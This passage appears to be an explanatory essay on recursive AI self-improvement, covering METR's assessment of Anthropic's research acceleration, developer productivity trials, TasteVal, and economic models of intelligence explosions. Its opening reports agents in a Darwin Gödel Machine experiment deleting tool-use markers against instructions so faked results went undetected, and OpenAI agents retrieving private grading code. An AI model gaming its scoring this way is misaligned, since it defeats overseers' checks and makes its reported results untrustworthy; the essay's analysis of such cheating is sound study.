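A more troubling possibility is that a system learns to pass the test without getting better at the task, as happened in one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments. Claude sometimes wrote out a fake command and a fake result instead of using a tool, and the researchers wanted agents that prevented this. The scaffold put markers in its log whenever Claude really used a tool, and the scoring program detected fakes by looking for those markers in Claude's own text. One line of agents made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect score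 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Claude could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when they left it visible. Cheating can also spread in a self-improving system. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to select high-scoring agents as parents, so an agent that cheats successfully is likely to have more descendants than one that doesn't cheat. The OpenAI agents cheated more directly in July, by retrieving private grading code.

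Secret test tasks and frequent changes to the scoring make cheating harder. Requiring proof that a change is an improvement would rule out changes that score well by luck, but it would not entirely prevent cheating. A Gödel machine proves that a change raises its utility, as its designers defined it. If they had defined success as an absence of suspicious markers, it could prove that deleting the markers would raise its utility.

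### Can a network understand its own weights?

Sceptics have a technical objection to the idea of a network redesigning itself. A programmer can read source code, see what each part is for and change it deliberately, but a network's weights don't show what they are for, and there are far too many to read. Zweiger and colleagues call it infeasible to put the weights into the model's own input, which would take seven billion tokens for their small model at one token per weight.

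Working out what the numbers mean is harder. Anthropic has a team of specialists for this, and in December 2026 its leaders changed the team's priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, although translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. If these specialists can't fully explain a network, a model about as capable as they are probably can't fully explain itself either.

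The experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that a network can partly understand its own weights. They overwrote eight rows of one table of weights in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, after which the copy solved nothing. The model, told only that some values were corrupt, wrote code to compare the tables and found one containing a weight 1,397 times the typical size. It capped the extreme values in that table and in 19 others, which brought the copy's score back to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping the damaged table alone would have brought the score back to 55%. The model had found the fault, but it could not tell that its other 19 repairs were doing harm. Damage this extreme is also much easier to spot than a subtle weakness in how a network reasons.

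This is a good argument against a model redesigning its mind by inspection but a poor one against self-improvement in general, because improving the training process doesn't require understanding the weights. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training without any interpretation of Gemini's weights. Human researchers have worked the same way throughout the history of deep learning, changing the data or the training method and checking whether the resulting model did better. An AI that did their job would need to understand training about as well as they do.

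Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI can advance recursively without any system modifying itself. Developers can automate the tasks of AI research one by one with separate tools. One tool might prepare data, another tune code and a third test the results, and each could help build better versions of the others. In Drexler's view, self-modifying agents would lose their usefulness even as they became easier to build, because automated research would already be supplying the improvements.

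The companies already work in much this way. Drexler answers the technical objection, but his argument also complicates the alarming scenario. If a whole research operation is what improves, a single model that escaped onto other machines would leave most of that operation behind and have to rebuild it before it could keep improving.

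## How much do AI systems already speed up AI research?

In October 2026 Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about twelve times faster at their own work, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a single task, a researcher's whole job and a company's rate of progress can speed up by very different amounts. For example, a researcher might spend ten hours writing a program and ten hours on other work, then wait 80 hours for an experiment to run. If AI writes the program in one hour, that task gets ten times faster, but the researcher's own work gets only 1.8 times faster (11 hours instead of 20) and the result arrives only 1.1 times faster (91 hours instead of 100).

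### Timing developers with and without AI

The most careful measurements are of single tasks, and the first showed that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, 246 in all, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's (2026) update on the trial. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, according to Fortune. Even afterwards, they believed it had made them about 20% faster, writes METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026).

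People can therefore be wrong even about whether AI helps them. But the trial used models from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about agents from late 2026.

In August 2025 METR started a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR considers both unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason.

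A trial can miss a large effect if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to one hour and doesn't help with the others, so it saves 27 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial finds no saving. METR thinks that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up by early 2026, but that its data can't show how much.

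Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but might never have thought it worth building without AI.

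### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

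Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

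Kwa tried to work out the gain from the code itself. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI doesn't speed up anything else they do. In the simplest version of his model,

research output = √(code × other work),

so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output.

Kwa shows that the estimated rise in research output barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will use the time they save on coding for other work. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI makes each hour of coding far more productive, about 23 times in one of his cases, which frees enough time to raise research output 2.75 times. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding. Each hour then needs to be only about four times as productive, and research output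 rises 3.1 times.

The quality of the code matters more. Kwa gets 2.3 to 2.7 if AI helps less with the important code. If AI also writes almost twice as many lines for the same job, as METR's first trial very roughly suggests, the figure falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

The model's weakest assumption may be that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they write more code because it has become easy and fun, the amount of code is a poor measure of its value. Kwa mentions colleagues who have used AI to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check.

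Even if each researcher produced 2.5 times as much, the company's research would not go 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research rises with researchers' speed to the power 0.55. By this formula, making researchers 2.5 times as fast would make research about 1.7 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

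### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can also measure a company's rate of progress from its models' scores, without relying on how fast staff think they are working. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

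Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times the old rate or three times it.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

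The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on how the index treats difficulty. A rise from 170 to 180 represents as much progress as one from 150 to 160 only if the index spaces out hard and easy tasks correctly. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

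When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic inflates its scores by tuning its models to its internal benchmarks. Part of the acceleration may also be Anthropic catching up after relatively slow progress before late 2025.

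Unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, but the newer internal models continue on the steeper trend. He also says that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they don't seem to have found it merely because they were looking for it.

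METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times its old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI would then be multiplying the rate of progress by about 1.6, rather than 1.9.

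The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Readers can't check how METR weighed these explanations and have to rely on its judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check. Commercial secrecy is a plausible reason for them, since a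 method that doubles one company's progress would be valuable to another.

METR's access also showed that public statements can lag behind private ones. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this, because its models were scoring too high on its tests for further gains to show. The private version of Anthropic's report added that the speedup had plausibly exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

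### From faster models to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

1. Progress comes from two sources, more training compute and better algorithms. Compute has not grown faster, so algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If each source used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two to four means that algorithms must contribute three. If algorithms used to contribute two units and compute one, they must now contribute five, which is 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are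 uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes research labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that progress in algorithms rises with √(labour × compute). If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Sustaining the new pace therefore takes more and more labour, and the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate. After several months, Cotra thinks, the necessary speed-up might be around ten times.

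A tenfold speed-up in this sense is more useful than ten times the staff, because people in a larger staff get in each other's way. Cotra compares the speed-up to every researcher at the company living through ten days for each day that passes outside it.

The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, since research that depends partly on compute can't go twice as fast just because the researchers do. Its estimate of the size is less convincing, because squaring a number magnifies any error in it. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to the range that METR said would not surprise it, and assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration.

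| Pace of progress compared with before | Labour needed if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress | Labour needed if they supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 25 times | 16 times |

The result also depends on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the necessary speed-up falls from a range of four to nine to about 3.5 to 7.4. If compute matters much more than labour, the necessary speed-up is far larger, perhaps so large that something other than labour would be a better explanation.

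Cotra notes that ten times closely matches what Anthropic's staff report. But their figure of about twelve comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. After the 2025 trial, it seems unwise to rely on this agreement.

Kwa's figure of 2.5 is much lower than Cotra's ten, but the two describe different times. Kwa used data from the spring and counted only help with code, while Cotra described October, when the staff had stronger models. Either estimate could still be too high or too low. Cotra's steps, applied in reverse, convert Kwa's 2.5 times the labour into about 1.6 times the progress in algorithms and 1.3 to 1.4 times the progress overall.

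Cotra goes on to extrapolate the acceleration to a date for superintelligence, which requires the further assumption that the speed-up feeds itself.

### Can a model choose better experiments than an expert?

Cotra's calculation treats AI as extra labour, but AI could also make better use of the chips. If better-chosen experiments let researchers learn twice as much per hour of compute, doubling progress would take 2 to 4.5 times as much labour, rather than 4 to 9 times.

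*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Its eight open-ended research tasks included choosing training data for a language model and protecting a model against hostile prompts. To separate judgment from programming skill, the researchers had the model under test only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one graphics chip, within a five-day limit.

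They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without using AI to design experiments or interpret the results, and the best attempt was the baseline for the models. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model counted as twice as efficient.

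Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' best solutions, regardless of how much computing they took, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no similar acceleration. A model can double its efficiency by finding an equally good solution in half the time, so the three-month figure doesn't measure how quickly AI is becoming a better scientist.

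Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted. In this classification, the solutions included combinations and modifications of published methods, but none had a newly invented component. The experts' solutions had none either. Models may be unable to invent such components, or tasks of this length may not call for them.

The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was due to chance. Training the same network twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

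Every task also came with a quick and reliable score, which researchers at a frontier company rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had seen the rule. With only four tasks, the fall could also be due to chance. If Opus 5.5 lost half its efficiency too, it would be roughly level with the experts.

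### The work that people still do

TasteVal gave both models and experts a problem to solve, so it didn't test who would pick the better problem. Anthropic's most impressive results have the same limitation. For example, Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success in advance for a regular test in which Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run faster. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

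In one AI safety study, a group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves. The study tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision a method could close. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

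Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step in research, using 129 points in real sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The rise between models is better evidence of improvement, since all of them faced the same moments.

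METR's assessment is similar. *Bot Mutiny* reports that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and better scores on those tasks may not mean equally better results in open-ended research.

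Anthropic replies that choosing directions is a small part of the work, which it estimates at less than a tenth. It says ideas as important as the design behind today's language models arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The exact fraction matters because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If that work used to take a fifth of a researcher's time, and each project still needs as much of it, AI can make the researcher at most five times as fast, even if it does everything else instantly. Cotra's tenfold speed-up would require the fraction to be no more than a tenth.

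## Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Suppose each improvement in AI helps researchers find another one 0.6 times as large. The total is then 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … times the first improvement, which never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times. If each improvement instead leads to another 1.2 times as large, the first ten add up to about 26 times the first, the first twenty add up to about 187 times, and the total grows without limit.

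AI improves itself in both cases, but only the ratio of 1.2 produces a runaway. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that AI would probably at some point gain enormous ability within weeks or hours. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* objects that this isn't mathematically inevitable, because progress could speed up for a while without exploding. Several 2026 papers tried to work out what ratio a runaway requires and what the ratio is now.

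### Why ideas get harder to find

These papers build on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less training compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. As an example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that better algorithms cut the time it takes to train a model as good at predicting text as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In Jones's model,

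yearly improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1 − β),

where A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour (leaving out a constant). The exponents are elasticities, so a 1% rise in L raises the yearly improvement by λ%. If λ is 0.7, doubling the labour raises the yearly improvement by only 62%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

β measures how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that β is 0.5 and efficiency has quadrupled. The yearly improvement is then twice as large as before, but it adds to a base four times as large, so the percentage growth has halved. Keeping the percentage constant would take more and more researchers.

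With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of A rises only if the exponent of A is greater than 1, meaning that discoveries make later ones so much easier that the rate of discovery increases more than in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues note that the exponent is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

AI researchers have also used up some of their easiest one-time gains. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, described a similar effect he called the "complexity brake", in which further progress gets harder as scientists understand more about intelligence.

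### The loop through better AI

All the researchers in Jones's model are human. Cunningham and colleagues add AI, which creates another loop because better algorithms produce a more capable AI system, which helps find better algorithms. They ask when this leads to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even though the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same.

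Four elasticities determine the answer:

- d is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones (1 − β in Jones's model).
- e is the effect of research effort on discovery (Jones's λ). Research effort combines the work of people and AI with the chips they use for experiments.
- m is the effect of AI capability on research effort.
- c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

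A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency changes the pace of discovery by d% directly. It also raises capability by c%, which raises research effort by m × c% and discovery by e × m × c%. Growth speeds up if discovery rises by more than 1% in total:

d + e × m × c > 1.

If d is 0.5 and the loop through AI adds 0.3, the total is 0.8 and growth slows down. If the loop adds 0.7, the total is 1.2 and growth speeds up. As long as d is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − d gives an equivalent condition that is easier to measure:

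[e ÷ (1 − d)] × m × c > 1.

The part in square brackets is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1% and stays there. The whole product is the ratio from the opening example, the further improvement that each 1% improvement eventually brings.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out the return to research. If that return is low enough, each new idea takes so much more work than the last that growth slows down, even when AI does all the research.

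Ability can stay finite even if the ratio is above 1. In the equations economists normally use, any exponent of A above 1 makes A infinite by some finite date, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this depends on the form of the equation. If A grows at a rate of A × log(A), for example, it grows faster than exponentially but is finite on every date. Starting from 10, it would reach about 520 after one unit of time and 24 million after two. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity.

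### Fifteen per cent per index point

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and chips. They also estimate, from the past relation between compute and index scores, that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. Tripling the efficiency would raise it by about seven points.

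The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Each 1% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further improvement of about 0.6%, as in the series that stops at 2.5.

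Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker. They also say the gain per point has been rising, so the average could understate the recent gain. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of it, the recent gain would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Nobody has measured productivity often enough to tell how the gain was spread across the points.

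The return to research is just as uncertain. The estimate of 1 relies on a finding that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth a year that also covers later stages of training. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. Even a gain of 9% would then be enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs have been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher than 15%.

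The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. Including this loop would make acceleration look easier to sustain. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out partly because it works more slowly than software changes.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast, no matter how capable the AI rewriting it is. Speeding up only some parts of training, as AlphaEvolve's faster routine did, also has a limit. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can improve are nearly perfect.

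A spurt might also be narrow, because the loop only needs AI that is good at improving algorithms. AI could become far better at that while improving slowly at most other work.

### More tasks and cheaper work

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the usual equations treat researchers as too interchangeable. In Jones's model, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. The model implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

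His own model divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can't yet do. AI progress can speed up research by letting AI do a larger share of the tasks, which he calls capability, or do more work per chip on the tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

AI has to become both more efficient and more capable to keep speeding up research. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that humans still do will hold up the whole project. Learning to do those tasks doesn't add workers, because the number of chips is fixed. Suppose a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers, and AI can do half of the tasks. If AI learns to do the other half, the chips still do the work of 1,000 researchers, spread over twice as many tasks. The company gains flexibility,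 but it needs more efficient AI to gain more workers.

Each condition compares how fast AI improves with how fast companies have had to add research staff. For efficiency, the calculation is

return = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research staff = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

The logarithmic growth rates mean that efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by a factor of about 2.4. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling in efficiency needed for the next doubling of research.

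Measuring capability is harder because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's 50% time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Three doublings would shrink the human share from 100% to 40%, then 16%, then about 6%. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra compute, he gets a capability return of 3.45, far above the required 1.

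Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

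The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an intelligence explosion when Tadepalli drew the inputs from ranges he chose to cover the published estimates. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share, and he warns against reading the figure as the chance of a real explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, since the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

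Efficiency growth is also the input that matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs would together remove 24%. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli combined four estimates of this growth. The last column shows the return each estimate would give by itself, calculated with his figure for research staff.

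| What the estimate measures | Yearly growth in efficiency | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a science exam, after removing hardware gains | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

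The estimate based on prices measures the right thing, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running them, not training them. But it relies on a few freely downloadable models over a short period. For the lowest estimate, researchers retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains since 2012 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. If only the remaining gains are available when compute is fixed, the efficiency condition fails by a factor of ten.

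Tadepalli's model also leaves out some important factors. It doesn't include researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could make an explosion harder. It gives no special role to AI with better judgement than any human researcher, and it never lets AI automate research completely. Better judgement or full automation could make an explosion easier.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that the loop returns only 0.6 of each gain, because the two papers address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli examines whether growth would eventually accelerate if automation continued at its recent pace. The loop could well be too weak to accelerate growth now and become strong enough once AI does most of the tasks.

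### Why fast progress can mislead

It might seem simpler to skip these calculations and see whether AI is improving faster and faster. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why this doesn't work. Mikhail Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a reproduction number for AI improvements, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

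R = χ × a ÷ σ.

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of this effect that lasts until the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones if the formula gives a value above 1, and its effects die away if the value is below 1.

Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2, and half of the potential gain is lost because people can't review the AI's ideas fast enough or the ideas fail in testing. R is then 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.75. If the company improves its testing enough to keep 80% of the gain, R rises to 1.2 and crosses the threshold, even though the AI is no more capable than before.

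The surviving fraction could also fall as companies use more AI. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, expects friction and repetition to grow as companies put more agents and compute on a problem. Extra agents add little if they all propose the same experiment.

Research spending doesn't appear in Burtsev's formula. If a company doubles its research effort, it makes discoveries faster but also uses up the easy ones faster, and in the simplest version of the model these two effects on R cancel out. The speed of progress therefore doesn't show whether a company has a self-amplifying loop. A company can progress very quickly with an R below 1, while an R just above 1 amplifies improvements so slowly at first that the effect looks like ordinary progress.

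A feedback loop too weak to cause runaway growth can still help AI reach a given level of ability decades sooner. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, AI takes 96 years to reach a very high level of ability without feedback, and 74 years with a loop whose R never exceeds 0.2. These numbers depend on assumptions he chose for the illustration and aren't a forecast.

Burtsev also finds that several companies can sustain a runaway together even when none could alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies produces 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.1. Measurements at a single company could therefore underestimate the danger, especially if staff and published methods move freely between companies.

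Finally, R can rise above 1 and then fall again. Within a given approach to AI, research gets harder as the best ideas run out, and the added difficulty eventually outweighs the help from AI. A new approach could start another period of acceleration.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

One of the most detailed cases against runaway self-improvement is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) by Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman at some narrow tasks, but he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that large gains in AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up their pace. Better AI may therefore be needed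 just to keep progress from slowing down, and may do little to speed it up.

Naam draws on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures make the loop too weak by a factor of only about 1.7 (15% divided by 9%). The difference comes from how much AI is estimated to have helped researchers. The table applies several spring 2026 estimates of this help to the same 16 index points and keeps the other inputs unchanged.

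| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Further gain from each 1% gain | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9.1% | 0.59% | 1.7 times |
| 2.5 times (Kwa) | 5.9% | 0.38% | 2.6 times |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey range) | 4.4% | 0.29% | 3.5 times |
| 1.4 times (bottom of METR's survey range) | 2.1% | 0.14% | 7.2 times |

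If the loop is five to ten times too weak, the total gain is only about 1.3 to 1.6 times. That could be right, because the lowest figure in METR's survey falls in this range and research also depends on chips. But Naam's range is at the pessimistic end, and it is an average over a period when AI went from helping little or not at all to helping a great deal.

Another problem is that Naam uses an estimate of how much AI helped human researchers in 2025 and early 2026, which is weak evidence about whether fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. When AI does all the work, a 1% gain in efficiency is the same as adding 1% more researchers, so the strength of the loop is roughly the return to research. Tadepalli lists earlier estimates of that return, with central values from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models. If the return is about 1, a fully automated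 loop is close to the threshold rather than five to ten times below it.

Naam admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, called it cogent but noted that it rests on many assumptions. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published in November, Smith (2026) wrote that he increasingly doubted this was the right debate for AI safety. When introducing Naam's essay, he had already pointed out that AI was improving fast enough to become strongly superhuman without any explosion. This is a good reason not to treat Naam's conclusion as reassuring, but it doesn't affect Naam's estimate.

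The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view moved in the opposite direction from Naam's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he had recently expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. After watching AI's progress in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, he came to believe automating AI research would compress an enormous amount of progress into a single year. His argument depends on AI research resembling those fields closely enough, while Naam's depends on it being much messier.

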